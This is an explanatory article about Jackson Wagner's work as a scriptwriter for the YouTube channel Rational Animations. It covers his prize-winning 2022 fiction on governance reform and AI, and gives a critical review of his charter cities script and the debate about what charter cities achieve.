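# Jackson Wagner's scriptwriting for Rational Animations

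## The channel, its writers and the videos credited to Wagner

Jackson Wagner is a scriptwriter for Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated explainers about AI safety, rationality and effective altruism. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them discuss their ideas on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), where Wagner describes himself as a Rational Animations scriptwriter with a particular interest in new institutions. Posts on the forum credit him by name with one published script, for a February 2024 video about charter cities. These are new cities within a host country that are allowed to write many of their own laws and design their own institutions.

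### The channel and its money

Two people started Rational Animations in February 2021. One of them introduced it on the EA Forum that May under the username Writer, chosen because he wrote the scripts. His post, *Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021), described a long-term mission of making high-quality animated videos to bring rationality and effective altruism to a broader audience, with fundraisers along the way. Rationality here is the study of how to reason well and avoid predictable mistakes, the main subject of a sister forum, LessWrong. At the time, Writer also narrated and advertised the videos, answered subscribers and did everything else except the animation and graphics.

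The YouTube account already held videos from Writer's teens, including one of an artificial neuron he had built in Minecraft. In 2021, most of the audience still came from those videos.

The first grant arrived in April 2021 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, and Writer put it towards equipment, six months' salary and a new narrator. Open Philanthropy, a big American grantmaker, recommended two grants totalling $285,000 in November 2021 and another $1 million in May 2023. In February 2024, the month of the charter cities video, it recommended €2.74 million over two years. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024), a partner foundation's record of that last grant, lists half that amount, €1.37 million (about $1.5 million), after a revision in January 2025, and gives no reason for the change. With the revision, Open Philanthropy's three rounds total roughly $2.8 million. The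 stated purpose each time was to cover animation costs for videos about AI and AI risk, with rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology as further topics. A video on charter cities fits these topics only loosely.

Advertising could not replace this money. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, AI-generated from public data in August 2026, estimates the channel's revenue at $70 to $228 a month. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would not pay for a studio.

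Rational Animations is now a US nonprofit, and the tax authorities recognised its exemption in October 2024. Ascani gave these details in an appeal for new board members, in which he named himself and Michela Biancini as co-founders. His account of the founding matches Writer's so closely that the two are almost certainly the same person. All three board members were also employees, which he called "not ideal". He wanted at least two independent directors who could decide matters such as staff pay. He reported 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views. By August 2026, OutlierKit listed 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views across 118 videos, with short clips accounting for about a quarter of the views.

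### From script to video

When Writer introduced the channel in 2021, a commenter asked whether anyone else reviewed the scripts before he made the videos. The commenter worried that a message to a mass audience is hard to take back, so a badly framed video about effective altruism could do damage for years. Writer thanked the commenter and changed the titles of two videos, which he could do straight away.

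By late 2023 the studio had a fuller process for writing scripts. The clearest description comes from Allen Liu and Writer, who published the script of a video on mind uploading, the idea of running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Liu was the primary scriptwriter. Writer, other team members and outside reviewers gave feedback, and the reviewers included several researchers whose work the script cites. The script follows a 2008 technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and has eleven reference notes, so a viewer can check most of its numbers.

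Once a script is written, the video goes through storyboarding, visual development (deciding what the characters and places look like), animation, and editing and compositing, in which editors combine separate layers into finished shots. Rational Animations listed these stages in March 2024, when it began selling them as services to outside clients. It also offered writing, including turning research into explainers or screenplays, so clients could bring their own script or hire the studio to write one for a video made elsewhere.

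The studio sometimes gets feedback on its scripts from forum readers. Wagner posted his draft of *Charter Cities* on the EA Forum before animation began and asked readers whether it presented the idea properly and clearly. A few months later, in October 2023, Writer advertised a bounty for feedback on a screenplay about AI risk.

### What the credits show

Wagner and Writer state at the top of their post for the charter cities video that Wagner wrote the script and Writer gave feedback. The evidence for the channel's other videos varies a good deal in quality. The table lists the credits relevant to Wagner's role, with dates mostly from Writer's list of his LessWrong posts.

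| Date | Subject of the video | Script credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Prediction markets, first video | No separate credit; Writer was then writing the channel's scripts |
| October 2023 | Ending extreme poverty with cash transfers | Allen Liu, with feedback from Writer |
| November 2023 | Mind uploading | Allen Liu, with feedback from Writer and others |
| December 2023 | Prediction markets, second video | No formal credit; the script's own jokes point to Writer |
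| January 2024 | A training accident with the language model GPT-2 | Jai, with rework by Writer |
| February 2024 | Charter cities | Jackson Wagner, with feedback from Writer |
| March 2024 | Decisions that saved many lives | Benjamin Hilton |
| February 2025 | Information hazards, or knowledge that is dangerous to spread | Allen Liu |
| May 2025 | How fast AI might take over all mental work | Allen Liu |
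| December 2025 | AI as a tool for global control | No writer identified |

Writer probably wrote both of the channel's videos on prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. Readers might most easily credit these videos to Wagner by mistake, because he lists such markets first among the institutions that interest him and his charter cities script refers to "a previous video of ours" on the subject. There, "ours" means the channel's. The first video came out in 2021, the year Writer told the forum that he wrote the scripts. For the second, Rational Animations' *Prediction markets* (2023), the best evidence is a running joke in the script, which is fairly convincing. It says that "the epistemically degenerate writer of this video" arranged a sponsorship worth 15 points of play money, and that the whole video exists so that Writer can beat a rival user in a referral ranking. The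 script doesn't mention Wagner.

Other scripts came from outside the small group of regular writers or were the work of several people. Writer (2024), in *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, credits Jai with the story of how a small coding error at OpenAI trained a model to produce the text its human raters disliked most. Writer adds that he contributed significant input and reworked the script. Two months later the channel collaborated on a video with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the effective altruism movement. According to Writer (2024), in *How people stopped dying from diarrhea so much (& other life-saving decisions)*, Benjamin Hilton adapted the script from part of a career guide by Benjamin Todd. Several later releases, such as *That Alien Message* and *The King and the Golem*, are animations of existing stories, so credit for each script belongs mostly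 to the story's author.

Between mid-2024 and summer 2025, the channel also released videos on mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to understand how an AI system works from its internal parts), AI systems that learn the wrong goal, and how people could supervise machines smarter than themselves. No forum post names Wagner as the writer of any of these. Writer's own list is weak evidence either way, because the charter cities video is missing from it as well, probably because LessWrong did not carry over co-authors when posts were imported from the EA Forum.

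*AI could be a tool for global control*, which Rational Animations released in December 2025, covers malicious use of AI, accidents, and the concentration of power in a few governments or corporations. Wagner had earlier mentioned, in a comment under the charter cities post, that the team was drafting a script on stable totalitarianism, meaning a repressive regime that lasts indefinitely because nothing can dislodge it. This overlap in subject is the only link between him and the video, and a survey of AI risks is a natural topic for the channel whoever is writing. He has no credits for 2026.

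Wagner's job title does not show which videos he wrote. At least three people with a regular role at the channel wrote scripts for it in 2023 and 2024, and others wrote single scripts, so "scriptwriter for Rational Animations" could describe someone who wrote many videos or only one. Wagner may also have commented on his colleagues' drafts, since Liu and Writer thank other members of the team without naming them. They also note that the production credits run at the end of the video, so the forum posts are only part of the record. An on-screen credit, unlike a shared interest, would be good reason to add a video to Wagner's list.

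### Prediction markets, Georgism and charter cities

Wagner's forum profile lists prediction markets, charter cities and Georgism as examples of the new institutions he cares about. All three appear in the charter cities script.

In a prediction market, the price of a bet is an estimate of how likely the event is. Rational Animations explained this in the second video with a question about the channel itself. If a market gives a 90% chance that the channel will reach 200,000 subscribers by the end of the year, a "yes" share costs 90 cents and a "no" share costs 10 cents, and whichever turns out to be correct pays a dollar. Someone who believes the real chance is 95% expects to gain 5 cents on every "yes" share, and buying them pushes up the "yes" price and the probability the market displays. Someone who believes the chance is 80% expects to gain 10 cents on every "no" share, and buying those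 pushes the "yes" price down.

Because the law tightly regulates betting with money, the video concentrates on Manifold Markets, a site where people bet internet points called Mana. To address whether people forecast carefully when only points are at stake, the video cites a test from October 2022 by Vincent Luczkow, a Manifold user. Luczkow took the site's yes-or-no markets at the middle of their lifespan and found that events priced at 10% happened close to 10% of the time, events at 20% close to 20% of the time, and so on up the scale. Forecasters call this property calibration.

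The calibration result is real but modest. If 40% of all questions turned out "yes", a site that showed 40% on every question would be perfectly calibrated and useless. A good market also has to move towards 0 or 100% on questions whose answers can be known in advance, which the calibration test does not measure. The script does warn viewers to distrust markets with little activity, and notes that Manifold's own calibration graph samples only markets with 15 or more traders.

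Georgism, named after the nineteenth-century American writer Henry George, is the view that public revenue should come mainly from taxing the value of land. Its supporters usually argue that taxes on wages or buildings discourage people from working or building, whereas a land tax does not reduce the amount of land. Wagner has described it on the forum as "a totally different way of valuing and taxing land" that might lead to better land use and faster, fairer development.

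The economist Paul Romer proposed the charter city in 2009. *The World's First Charter City?* (2011), a notice on his website, describes it as a new kind of city with rules that favour democracy and trade. According to 80,000 Hours' *Mark Lutter on trying to end poverty by founding well-governed ‘charter’ cities*, Romer's version had a host country invite another country with better legal institutions to govern part of its territory. Later advocates, Mark Lutter and Tamara Winter among them, dropped the foreign government. Wagner and Writer use the term in this later sense, although their script presents the idea as Romer's. Their charter city remains under the host's constitution, criminal code and treaties, but sets its own rules for immigration, tax, business and the civil courts.

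A special economic zone is more familiar and more limited than a charter city. It is an area, often a port or an industrial park, where a country applies lower tariffs, lower taxes or lighter rules. The zone keeps most national rules, while Lutter and Winter want a charter city to write its rules from scratch. *Thinking About Special Zones at the City Scale*, from New York University's Marron Institute, argues that a successful reform in a small industrial park has little room to spread, whereas a city-sized site could eventually house millions of people. It adds that if nobody comes, most of the land stays undeveloped. That is a fair point about land, but a government that agrees to a charter city also has to give up some of its power to make rules, which Wagner's script treats as the harder problem.

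## Wagner's earlier writing on institutions and the future, 2021 to 2023

In an older version of his forum profile, Wagner described himself as a satellite navigation engineer and did not mention scriptwriting. His 2021 posts cover topics such as nuclear strategy, the Toba supervolcano and an estimate of the size of heaven. He explored new institutions most fully in a May 2022 story about how the world might survive advanced AI. The story already features prediction markets, charter cities and land value taxes.

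### The worldbuilding contest

Wagner wrote the story for a worldbuilding contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from new technology and steer it towards good uses. In early 2022 the institute offered more than $100,000 in prizes for inventing detailed fictional versions of our world in 2045.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* set the main facts of the world that entrants had to describe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work, has existed for at least five years. The US, the EU and China hold an uneasy balance of power. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright. Entrants had to explain how the world got there through a timeline from 2022, two short stories about a day in someone's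 life, a piece of art, music or video, and answers to set questions, such as how their world had avoided an AI arms race. The institute hoped the answers would include ideas for its own policy work.

Several forum readers thought the rules contradicted each other. They expected AGI to be followed within a couple of years by AI far beyond human ability, so they found it implausible that the same three powers would still be in rough balance five years after AGI. One organiser replied that such a fast leap was not guaranteed, and that the contest deliberately kept most of the world familiar to vary one thing at a time.

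Another reader worried that when a story must end happily, its writers will assume whatever suits the plot about things nobody controls, such as how quickly AI improves or how hard it is to make safe. If people had been asked in January 2020 for optimistic stories about Covid, the reader argued, they would have described a milder virus and better masks, and governments that planned around those stories would have planned badly. The reader thought a fair entry should start from realistic conditions and reach the good outcome through people's actions, however difficult.

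A commenter who was probably Wagner had defended the rules earlier in the same discussion. The commenter described the task as telling "the most realistic possible story under a set of unrealistic constraints", and Wagner later used the same words about his own entry. The commenter argued that a detailed, unlikely story can still describe a goal worth aiming at, just as a rocket company's plan to get from its first launch to Mars once read like science fiction.

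The contest drew 144 teams from 44 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, and twenty became finalists. Wagner entered with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. Their world, "Peace Through Prophecy", took second place, according to the institute's *Imagine A World* (2023). The rules allowed two second prizes of $10,000 each.

### From a Chinese reform to the Delhi Accords

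Wagner explains his reasons in the introduction to *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* (2022), excerpts he posted to the EA Forum. He thinks current governments are not up to handling advanced AI, and his main evidence is that most countries handled Covid badly. He quotes the essayist Gwern, who argued that the pandemic was an easy test: experts had warned of one for decades, it spread slowly enough to watch, and cheap measures worked against it.

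Wagner then describes the usual plan on LessWrong. Researchers would first solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. They would then build an aligned AI much smarter than any human and use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls this "a decent Plan A", but suspects it would work less well if AI improves gradually and many groups have systems of similar strength. His story is a Plan B, in which governments improve their decision-making enough to cooperate on AI while the technical research continues.

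The story's history starts in 2024, when China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Most provinces make modest changes, but a few let economic models set certain tax rates, use AI research assistants to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combine AI with prediction markets. These experiments go better than anyone expected.

Wagner gives three reasons why the reforms then spread. Even weak AI makes forecasting, planning and administration cheaper, and these make up much of a government's work. Rival cities and countries copy whatever seems to have made their neighbours richer. And each reform makes the next one easier. For example, a government that consults a prediction market might learn from it that a different voting system would work better.

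In the story's United States, people still elect Congress, but instead of passing laws and budgets directly, its members debate and adjust a weighted index of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Traders bet on whether a proposed law would raise or lower the index, and a law with a positive forecast passes automatically if it is easy to understand and respects basic rights. This is a version of futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that voters should choose the goals and prediction markets should choose the means. In the usual design, traders bet on the value of the index with the law and without it. If they expect 103 with the law and 100 without, the law passes, and everyone who bet on the index without the law gets their money back.

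In the story, better virtual reality lets people work from anywhere, so groups with a shared religion or hobby move to a small town together. Towns pay for libraries, parks and small businesses through quadratic funding, which matches private donations with public money and favours projects with many small donors. The public money in the story comes mostly from land value taxes. The formula adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the total. If 100 people each give $1 to a library, it awards the library $10,000, whereas a single gift of $100 earns $100. In practice, a fund scales the awards down to fit its budget. The most radical experiments are charter cities, such as Próspera in Honduras and others mostly in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. They have partial legal sovereignty and try out new systems of regulation, much as China's provinces do.

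None of this makes AI safe by itself. In the 2030s, governments nationalise most of the leading AI laboratories and some restrict access to supercomputers, but they keep deploying new systems with little thought for alignment. In 2038, military AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive positions, and each side's moves provoke the other's. For about a day, the US and China each believe that the other is invading. High-level talks end the crisis. People call it the Flash Crash War, after the sudden stock market crash of 2010 in which automated trading systems interacted in a similar way.

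The scare makes AI the top concern of leaders and the public, and the better institutions quickly identify alignment as the problem to solve. In 2040 the major powers adopt the Delhi Accords. They merge the top laboratories into one international Alignment Project, take control of chip factories and supercomputers, and ban dangerous research elsewhere. They also secure nuclear command systems and the technology for synthesising viruses. Companies and individuals can still use approved AI systems remotely. Inside the project, rival teams attack one another's work and combine several safety methods, hoping to build a system only slightly smarter than people that can help with the next step.

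### Weak links in the story's argument

Wagner argues for the spread of reform more carefully than for the rest of the chain. Governments do copy successful neighbours, and AI would plausibly make some official work cheaper. But in the story they copy whatever raises economic growth, and a government could become very good at growth without becoming any more careful about AI. It might build dangerous systems faster. Something like this happens in the story's 2030s, when governments that have been improving for years still neglect alignment until they nearly go to war.

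So the reforms mainly improve how governments respond to a warning, which would still be worth a lot if Covid is a fair guide to how they respond now. But the happy ending depends on a warning that is frightening, nearly harmless and early enough. In the story, it arrives a few years before anyone discovers how to build truly superhuman AI. The reader of the contest rules had complained about this kind of convenient setting.

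There is also a problem with using markets to spot a distant catastrophe. In the comments on the Future of Life Institute's post, a reader discussing the contest rules pointed out that long-term bets tie up money for years, and that people who expect AI to transform everything have little reason to want the winnings afterwards. The reader had the forecasting site Metaculus in mind and dropped the complaint about tied-up money after learning that forecasters there don't stake any, but traders in a futarchy do. Human extinction would also leave nobody to collect winnings, and Wagner's excerpts don't explain how a market that scores laws by life expectancy and GDP would give it proper weight.

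His explanation for the Delhi Accords borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Wagner's superpowers cooperate because AI will make the future so strange that nobody can tell who would win or lose. The comparison is imperfect because a country with the best laboratories in 2040 would know that it was ahead, even if it couldn't predict the far future, and might well prefer to stay there. The Accords also cap economic growth to reduce competition between countries. But competition for growth spread the good institutions in the first place, and the excerpts leave open what would keep governments improving once that competition slows.

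Wagner concedes much of this. He ends the post with a "Note of Caution" that the real world probably won't be so lucky, and that even his cooperative future might fail to solve alignment. He also thinks better government takes a long time to build, so it might help a lot in 2070 but not by 2030. When he returned to the contest discussion as a finalist, he said his entry was "playing on easy mode" mostly because it made the adoption of new institutions look effortless. He considered real reform achievable but "a bit of a longshot", and hoped the story would motivate people to work on it.

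The story's only comment on the EA Forum came in January 2023, from a reader who cited Vaintrob's 2021 post *Issues with Futarchy*, which concluded that effective altruists should not spend resources on promoting futarchy. Wagner did not reply there. The objection applies more to the story's American reforms than to its general case for experiments, which doesn't depend on futarchy succeeding.

### Wagner's case for experiments

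In the introduction to the story, Wagner also argues that effective altruists who want institutional reform concentrate too much on getting into prestigious institutions and improving them from the inside. He wants to add small, radical experiments outside those institutions, such as charter cities and experimental communities where people could test very different ideas of good government. This is the clearest early statement of the view behind the charter cities script.

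A few weeks later he recommended four contest finalists to forum readers, including his own entry, which he cheerfully called the best. *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* summarises his story in three steps: governments adopt tools that help them decide more wisely, competition spreads the tools, and the more capable civilisation cooperates on AI. The tools include liquid democracy, in which people can vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust.

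Wagner was more specific about the real-world changes he wanted when he answered a forum question about systemic change. He wished more organisations like the Center for Election Science, an American nonprofit that promotes better voting methods, would experiment with ways of organising people and designing democratic institutions. He was excited about the Charter Cities Institute because new cities could press existing countries to serve their citizens better, an idea known as governance competition. As far as he knew, no big organisation was campaigning for wider use of prediction markets or quadratic funding, although he considered them among the most promising routes to large systemic change. His answer is a useful list of gaps, but he did not estimate what such organisations might achieve for their money.

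The Future of Life Institute featured the story again in September 2023, in the first episode of a podcast about the eight winning worlds. Wagner and Oatley discussed their entry with the host, Guillaume Riesen. The institute described their world as mostly about community, a different emphasis from Wagner's own summaries, and said it did not endorse the ideas in the series. Wagner posted about the podcast on the forum that October. He joked that, unlike the institute, he fully endorsed one of the ideas, his own, and repeated his view that effective altruists underrate experiments with new institutions.

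By then Wagner had posted his draft of the charter cities script. In a comment under it, he wrote that he would like to see charter cities in rich, well-run countries too. He imagined a large American city with a land tax instead of an income tax, legal prediction markets, looser rules on new medical technology and perhaps stricter ones on food and the environment. He left this out of the script because it seemed too niche for an introduction to charter cities, which people usually discuss in connection with poorer countries.

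Wagner does not present the script as an adaptation of the story. Both deal with testing new institutions in a small place so that others can copy what works, but the script's argument doesn't involve AI. He told a commenter that the video would add some variety to a channel with many technical AI alignment videos coming up. Leaving AI out also gave him less to prove, because a charter city can be worth trying for its residents' sake, even if it never helps governments agree on an AI treaty.

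## The charter cities script, from draft to video, 2023 to 2024

Wagner posted his draft, *Charter Cities*, on the EA Forum on 18 July 2023, and the final script came out with the video on 18 February 2024. In between, he added a passage on political obstacles, replaced one important example and updated several figures. In both versions he argues that growth has reduced poverty more than aid has, that good institutions help countries grow, and that old institutions are hard to reform, so it may be easier to build a new city with new rules.

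### From aid to a new city

Wagner and Writer open with foreign aid, which saves lives every day but did not make today's rich countries rich. Almost everyone was poor until the 1700s. Industry then raised living standards for hundreds of millions of people, and growth still does far more than aid to reduce poverty. Their main example is Singapore, where output per person rose from $428 in 1960 to about $83,000, life expectancy from 65 to 85 years, and literacy from 57% to 97%.

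The evidence for this part is strong. China's growth alone has lifted more than 800 million people out of poverty since 1980, as the Charter Cities Institute points out. But the income figures for Singapore are a bit misleading. They appear not to be adjusted for inflation, and American prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1960, so the real increase is closer to 20-fold than to the 190-fold a viewer would calculate.

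Wagner then asks why some countries grow faster than others. He says "one important factor" is institutions, such as quick and honest courts, governments that can build roads and power lines, and laws that keep people's savings safe. Few economists would object to that, but supporters of charter cities often go further and treat institutions as the main cause of growth, which is much less certain. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed charter cities in 2021, tentatively gave institutions 30 to 50% of the credit for growth. It noted that the best-known studies rely on coarse data, and that some economists think people's education and skills matter more. Singapore also had a good location for trade and attracted skilled immigrants, and a new city can't get either just by copying its laws.

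Old institutions are hard to change because the people who benefit from them resist. In his July 2009 talk, *Why the world needs charter cities*, Romer gave the example of a country whose electric company had to sell power below cost. The company lost money on every unit, so it had no reason to connect more homes. When the president tried to raise prices, businesses and consumers protested, and he gave up. Romer proposed leaving the old rules alone and starting a city on empty land, where new rules would apply only to people who chose to move there.

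Wagner's own example, Itana, is very similar. It is a small town under construction near Lagos, led by the Nigerian entrepreneur Iyinolowa Aboyeji and aimed at technology workers from across Africa. Nigeria supplies power for less than eight hours a day, partly because the government keeps the price so low that companies lose money delivering it. If Itana could write its own business rules, it could pay more for a steadier supply. Its developers also want to grant visas without the usual wait of several months and make it easy to register a company.

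Itana makes the idea easy to picture, but all of this is what its developers hope to do. Wagner lists the national grid's collapses among Nigeria's problems but doesn't explain how a town that pays more would avoid them.

He also explains why anyone would need a new city to try out better regulations. The United Nations expects cities to gain 2.5 billion people by 2050, and Lagos has doubled to 16 million in twenty years. These people will need homes, pipes and power lines anyway, so some of these could be built in places with better rules. That is a good reason to build new cities, although a town for technology workers would house few of the people now leaving the countryside.

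### The missing guarantor

Wagner leaves out the foreign government in Romer's plan, whose role was to make promises to investors believable. In an essay for Prospect in early 2010, Romer described what economists call a commitment problem. A poor country's leaders may sincerely promise investors fair rules, but they cannot stop the next government from breaking the promise after the investors have paid for a port. He wanted a developed country to enforce the city's charter under a treaty, as Britain had done in Hong Kong. Singapore had tried a weaker arrangement in the 1990s, when it helped to run new cities in China and Indonesia. Local governments there kept discretionary powers and used them to interfere once Singapore had spent heavily on infrastructure.

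Romer's team wanted somebody credible to guarantee the charter, but did not insist on a rich foreign partner. In *Charter Cities Basics*, Fuller separated the roles of host, source of residents and guarantor, and allowed one country to fill all three, as China did in Shenzhen.

There are sensible reasons to drop the foreign guarantor. Rethink Priorities thought few countries would agree to one and that the arrangement would look like colonialism. But Wagner puts nothing in its place. Without a guarantor, a host government might seize a successful city or ruin it by governing badly. A commenter on his draft raised this danger, but the final script does not discuss it.

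### Inspiration, competition and experimentation

Wagner thinks the benefits of a charter city could spread far beyond the people who move there, and he gives three ways this might happen.

In the final script, Wagner uses Hong Kong, whose economic policies encouraged Chinese provinces to liberalise, as an example of how successful reforms could inspire the rest of the country. Romer used the same history in his talk. Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, first opened four special economic zones, followed by fourteen coastal cities, and their success built support for a market economy across the country.

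This is the best historical evidence in the script, but it may not carry over to other countries. Rethink Priorities was unsure how much of China's reform came from the example of Shenzhen and how much from outside pressure to trade. China also had an enormous population and was unusually far from a market economy, so it had more to gain from reform than almost any country would now. And a president who agrees to a charter city probably believes in such reforms already, so the city's success might not change much. Hong Kong is also an awkward example for Wagner's version of the idea. It was a British colony, and Romer thought investors came partly because they trusted British rules.

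The second benefit is governance competition, in which a bad government has to behave better or lose its best people to a nearby charter city. This is plausible, but Wagner argues for it without giving an example of a government that improved for this reason. It also requires the bad government to let people leave. If the city is in the same country, that government may also have the power to close it.

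Wagner is most excited by the chance to experiment with new laws and institutions. Próspera, in Honduras, has its own legal framework, and Telosa, a planned American city, is meant to use ideas from Georgism. Other cities could try prediction markets or liquid democracy, much like the governments in his 2022 story. He reports no results from any of these. Rethink Priorities estimated that construction could easily last a decade and that researchers would want at least another decade to judge the outcome. With only a few cities, all different, they would struggle to tell which law had caused the results. The Charter Cities Institute itself has advised the first charter cities to copy what already works elsewhere, so the most promising projects may be the least experimental.

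At the end, Wagner compares charter cities with American democracy, which was a strange experiment 250 years ago and later spread across the world. Under the LessWrong copy of *Charter Cities*, a reader objected that people had known about democracy all along. Wagner replied that running an entire large country that way was still a big step, about as odd as a modern state choosing its leaders by the elaborate lotteries of medieval Venice. He has a point about the novelty, but American democracy succeeded and many other experiments failed. The comparison can persuade viewers not to dismiss an idea for being strange, but it isn't evidence that charter cities will work.

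### What readers of the draft saw

Wagner updated the draft on the forum after its first critics commented. The main change seems to be a new section between the defence of building whole cities and the three wider benefits. He told readers in his replies that he was adding it, having earlier cut sections on special economic zones and political difficulty to save space. The first public version therefore probably went straight from the growth of Lagos to the benefits. That version introduced Romer as a Nobel-winning economist and left out his failed projects in Madagascar and Honduras.

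One forum reader thought the draft was a good introduction for newcomers but a little too much like an advertisement. The reader listed several doubts from the Rethink Priorities report and complained that Wagner had included a charter city that might count as a success while omitting the failures. Another, harsher reader said that viewers who trusted the video because of Romer's Nobel prize, and then learned that he had walked away, would feel deceived and stop trusting the channel. This reader didn't object to a persuasive video, as long as it dealt with the major criticisms. A commenter on LessWrong noticed that the draft skipped the practical difficulties but thought that was acceptable in an introduction.

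Wagner replied that he was aiming for something between persuasion and a typical forum post, with a "positive-but-not-propaganda" tone like that of Future Perfect, Vox's section on effective altruist topics. He worried that details of development economics would bore viewers who came to the channel for videos about human extinction and the colonisation of the galaxy. He thought they would understand from the channel's other subjects that charter cities were a risky bet. He also admitted that he was a huge fan of the idea and might have drifted too close to propaganda.

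His defence of the tone is reasonable for a 10-to-15-minute video, the length he was aiming for, but it doesn't really excuse the omission about Romer, which took only a paragraph to fix.

### The estimate behind the criticism

The report that the first critic cited came out in June 2021. David Bernard and Jason Schukraft wrote it for Rethink Priorities with money from Open Philanthropy, which also funds Rational Animations. They started from a model in *The Case for Charter Cities Within the Effective Altruist Framework*, a 2019 Charter Cities Institute paper by Mason. Mason assumed that the host country's income per person would grow by 4% a year and that a charter city's would grow somewhat faster. He estimated how much good a donor could do by helping to create such a city. Over 50 years, his three scenarios gave very different results.

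| Mason's scenario | Residents | Extra growth per year | Delay before extra growth | Institute's share of the credit | Cost to the institute | Units of value per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 500,000 | 2.5 points | 2 years | 50% | $1 million | 285,917 |
| Neutral | 100,000 | 1.5 points | 6 years | 35% | $2.5 million | 8,188 |
| Pessimistic | 50,000 | 0.5 points | 10 years | 20% | $5 million | 332 |

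On the same scale, Deworm the World, a charity that treats children for parasitic worms, scored 6,721, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, scored 384. So the neutral city scored slightly higher than Deworm the World, and the pessimistic one slightly lower than GiveDirectly.

Rethink Priorities replaced most of these fixed numbers with ranges. It assumed that a donor would bring the city forward by ten years, and it valued doubling one person's income for a year at $60,000. If a city grows by 5.5% a year while its host country grows by 4%, after ten years its residents earn about 15% more than they otherwise would. That is roughly a fifth of a doubling, worth about $12,400 per resident in that year in the model. The model adds up these benefits over 50 years, discounts later ones for the risk that the city fails, credits the donor with 15 to 35% of the total, and divides that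 share by the donor's costs.

The result depends heavily on how much extra growth a charter city would produce. Rethink Priorities based its estimate on a 2017 World Bank study of special economic zones, which used satellite images of lights at night to estimate economic activity. Only 65 of 346 zones clearly grew faster than their country, and the typical zone grew slightly slower. Rethink Priorities therefore assumed that extra growth would most likely be near zero, with a small chance of being very high, and that any advantage would shrink over time.

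On these assumptions, each dollar would produce an expected $127 of benefit over 50 years. There is a 5% chance of more than $1,000 and a 40 to 50% chance of a negative return, meaning the city grew more slowly than its host. The average is high despite that risk because a few cities would be very successful. The charities most highly recommended by the evaluator GiveWell return around $1,000 per dollar on the same scale, and charter cities would need about 170 years to catch up.

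The researchers warned readers not to take these figures literally. The World Bank study covered zones of up to 10 square kilometres, and the larger zones tended to do better. Ten square kilometres is about the smallest area the Charter Cities Institute recommends for a city. The model also leaves out every benefit beyond the city, including all three that Wagner describes.

Mark Lutter, the institute's founder, published a reply in July 2021. He thought Shenzhen was a better comparison than a typical zone, because it covered more than 320 square kilometres and had wide powers to set its own rules. Income per person there rose from $122 in 1980 to $13,196 in 2008. He gave a new charter city a 20% chance of growing about 6 percentage points a year faster than its host country, and a 5% chance of growing more than 10 points faster. He found it hard to see how such a city could do harm, since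 private investors would pay for the infrastructure and lose their own money if it failed. He argued that even a tenth of China's success would lift 80 million people out of poverty.

Lutter is right that small industrial zones are a poor guide to a city. But his probabilities are personal estimates, and he accepts that Shenzhen is an extreme outlier. Bernard had already objected on the forum that looking only at Shenzhen was cherry-picking. He would have preferred an analysis of all the large zones with several industries and real autonomy, but could not find one. Without it, neither side has a reliable estimate of the most important number in the model.

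### Wagner's replies on zones, cost and wider effects

Wagner took Lutter's side on special economic zones. He expected a charter city's freedom to redesign its own government to matter much more than its larger size. He also pointed out that the projects in Madagascar and Honduras had failed to get started, and that nobody had spent a billion dollars on a city that then went bankrupt. The two cases are therefore relevant to the chance of getting a charter city built, but they are little help in predicting how well a finished one would work.

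He expected private investors to pay for construction in the hope of a profit. Effective altruists could spread the idea and help the various parties cooperate without spending billions themselves. This answers the complaint that new cities are expensive, but it does not improve Rethink Priorities' estimate. Rethink Priorities had counted only the cost of advocacy and technical advice and still put the return below that of the best charities.

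Wagner agreed with the report that the wider effects were uncertain, and said they were also what he found most inspiring. He argued that somebody should try a few charter cities, because there was no other good way to find out what those effects would be. This is his strongest reply, since Rethink Priorities also thought that most of the value might lie in these effects, but it suspected that governments could get most of them more cheaply by changing some laws in an existing town or region. Neither Wagner's answer nor the video considers that option.

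### Madagascar and Honduras

The passage Wagner added begins with the power a government has to give up, which is awkward for a plan meant to make reform easier. He presents charter cities as a bolder form of special economic zone, admits that they are "a tall order", and then describes Romer's two attempts. The passage makes the script much more honest, but both of its historical examples need correcting.

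The script wrongly says that the project in Madagascar collapsed when voters removed the president's party. A coup removed President Marc Ravalomanana less than two months after he had agreed to two charter cities. Opponents had stirred up anger over his plan to lease more than 1.2 million hectares to the South Korean company Daewoo. Romer had nothing to do with that deal, but the new government denounced his project as treason. The Rethink Priorities report that a reader had recommended to Wagner mentioned the coup, but the mistake stayed in the final script. It makes the failure look like bad luck in an ordinary election, when fear of giving land to foreigners had helped bring down a government, and any charter city with foreign investors could provoke the same fear.

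Wagner writes that Romer thought corporate special interests had corrupted his vision in Honduras. Romer's statements from the time are mostly about government secrecy. In December 2011, President Porfirio Lobo named him and four others to a Transparency Commission that would oversee the new regions. The government never published the decree, so the commission had no legal existence. In September 2012, Romer learned from the press that a government agency had signed an agreement with a private company, and officials refused to show him the agreement. He called the affair "an important failure of transparency" in a statement to the media, which is included in Marginal Revolution's *Paul Romer on what happened in Honduras* (2012).

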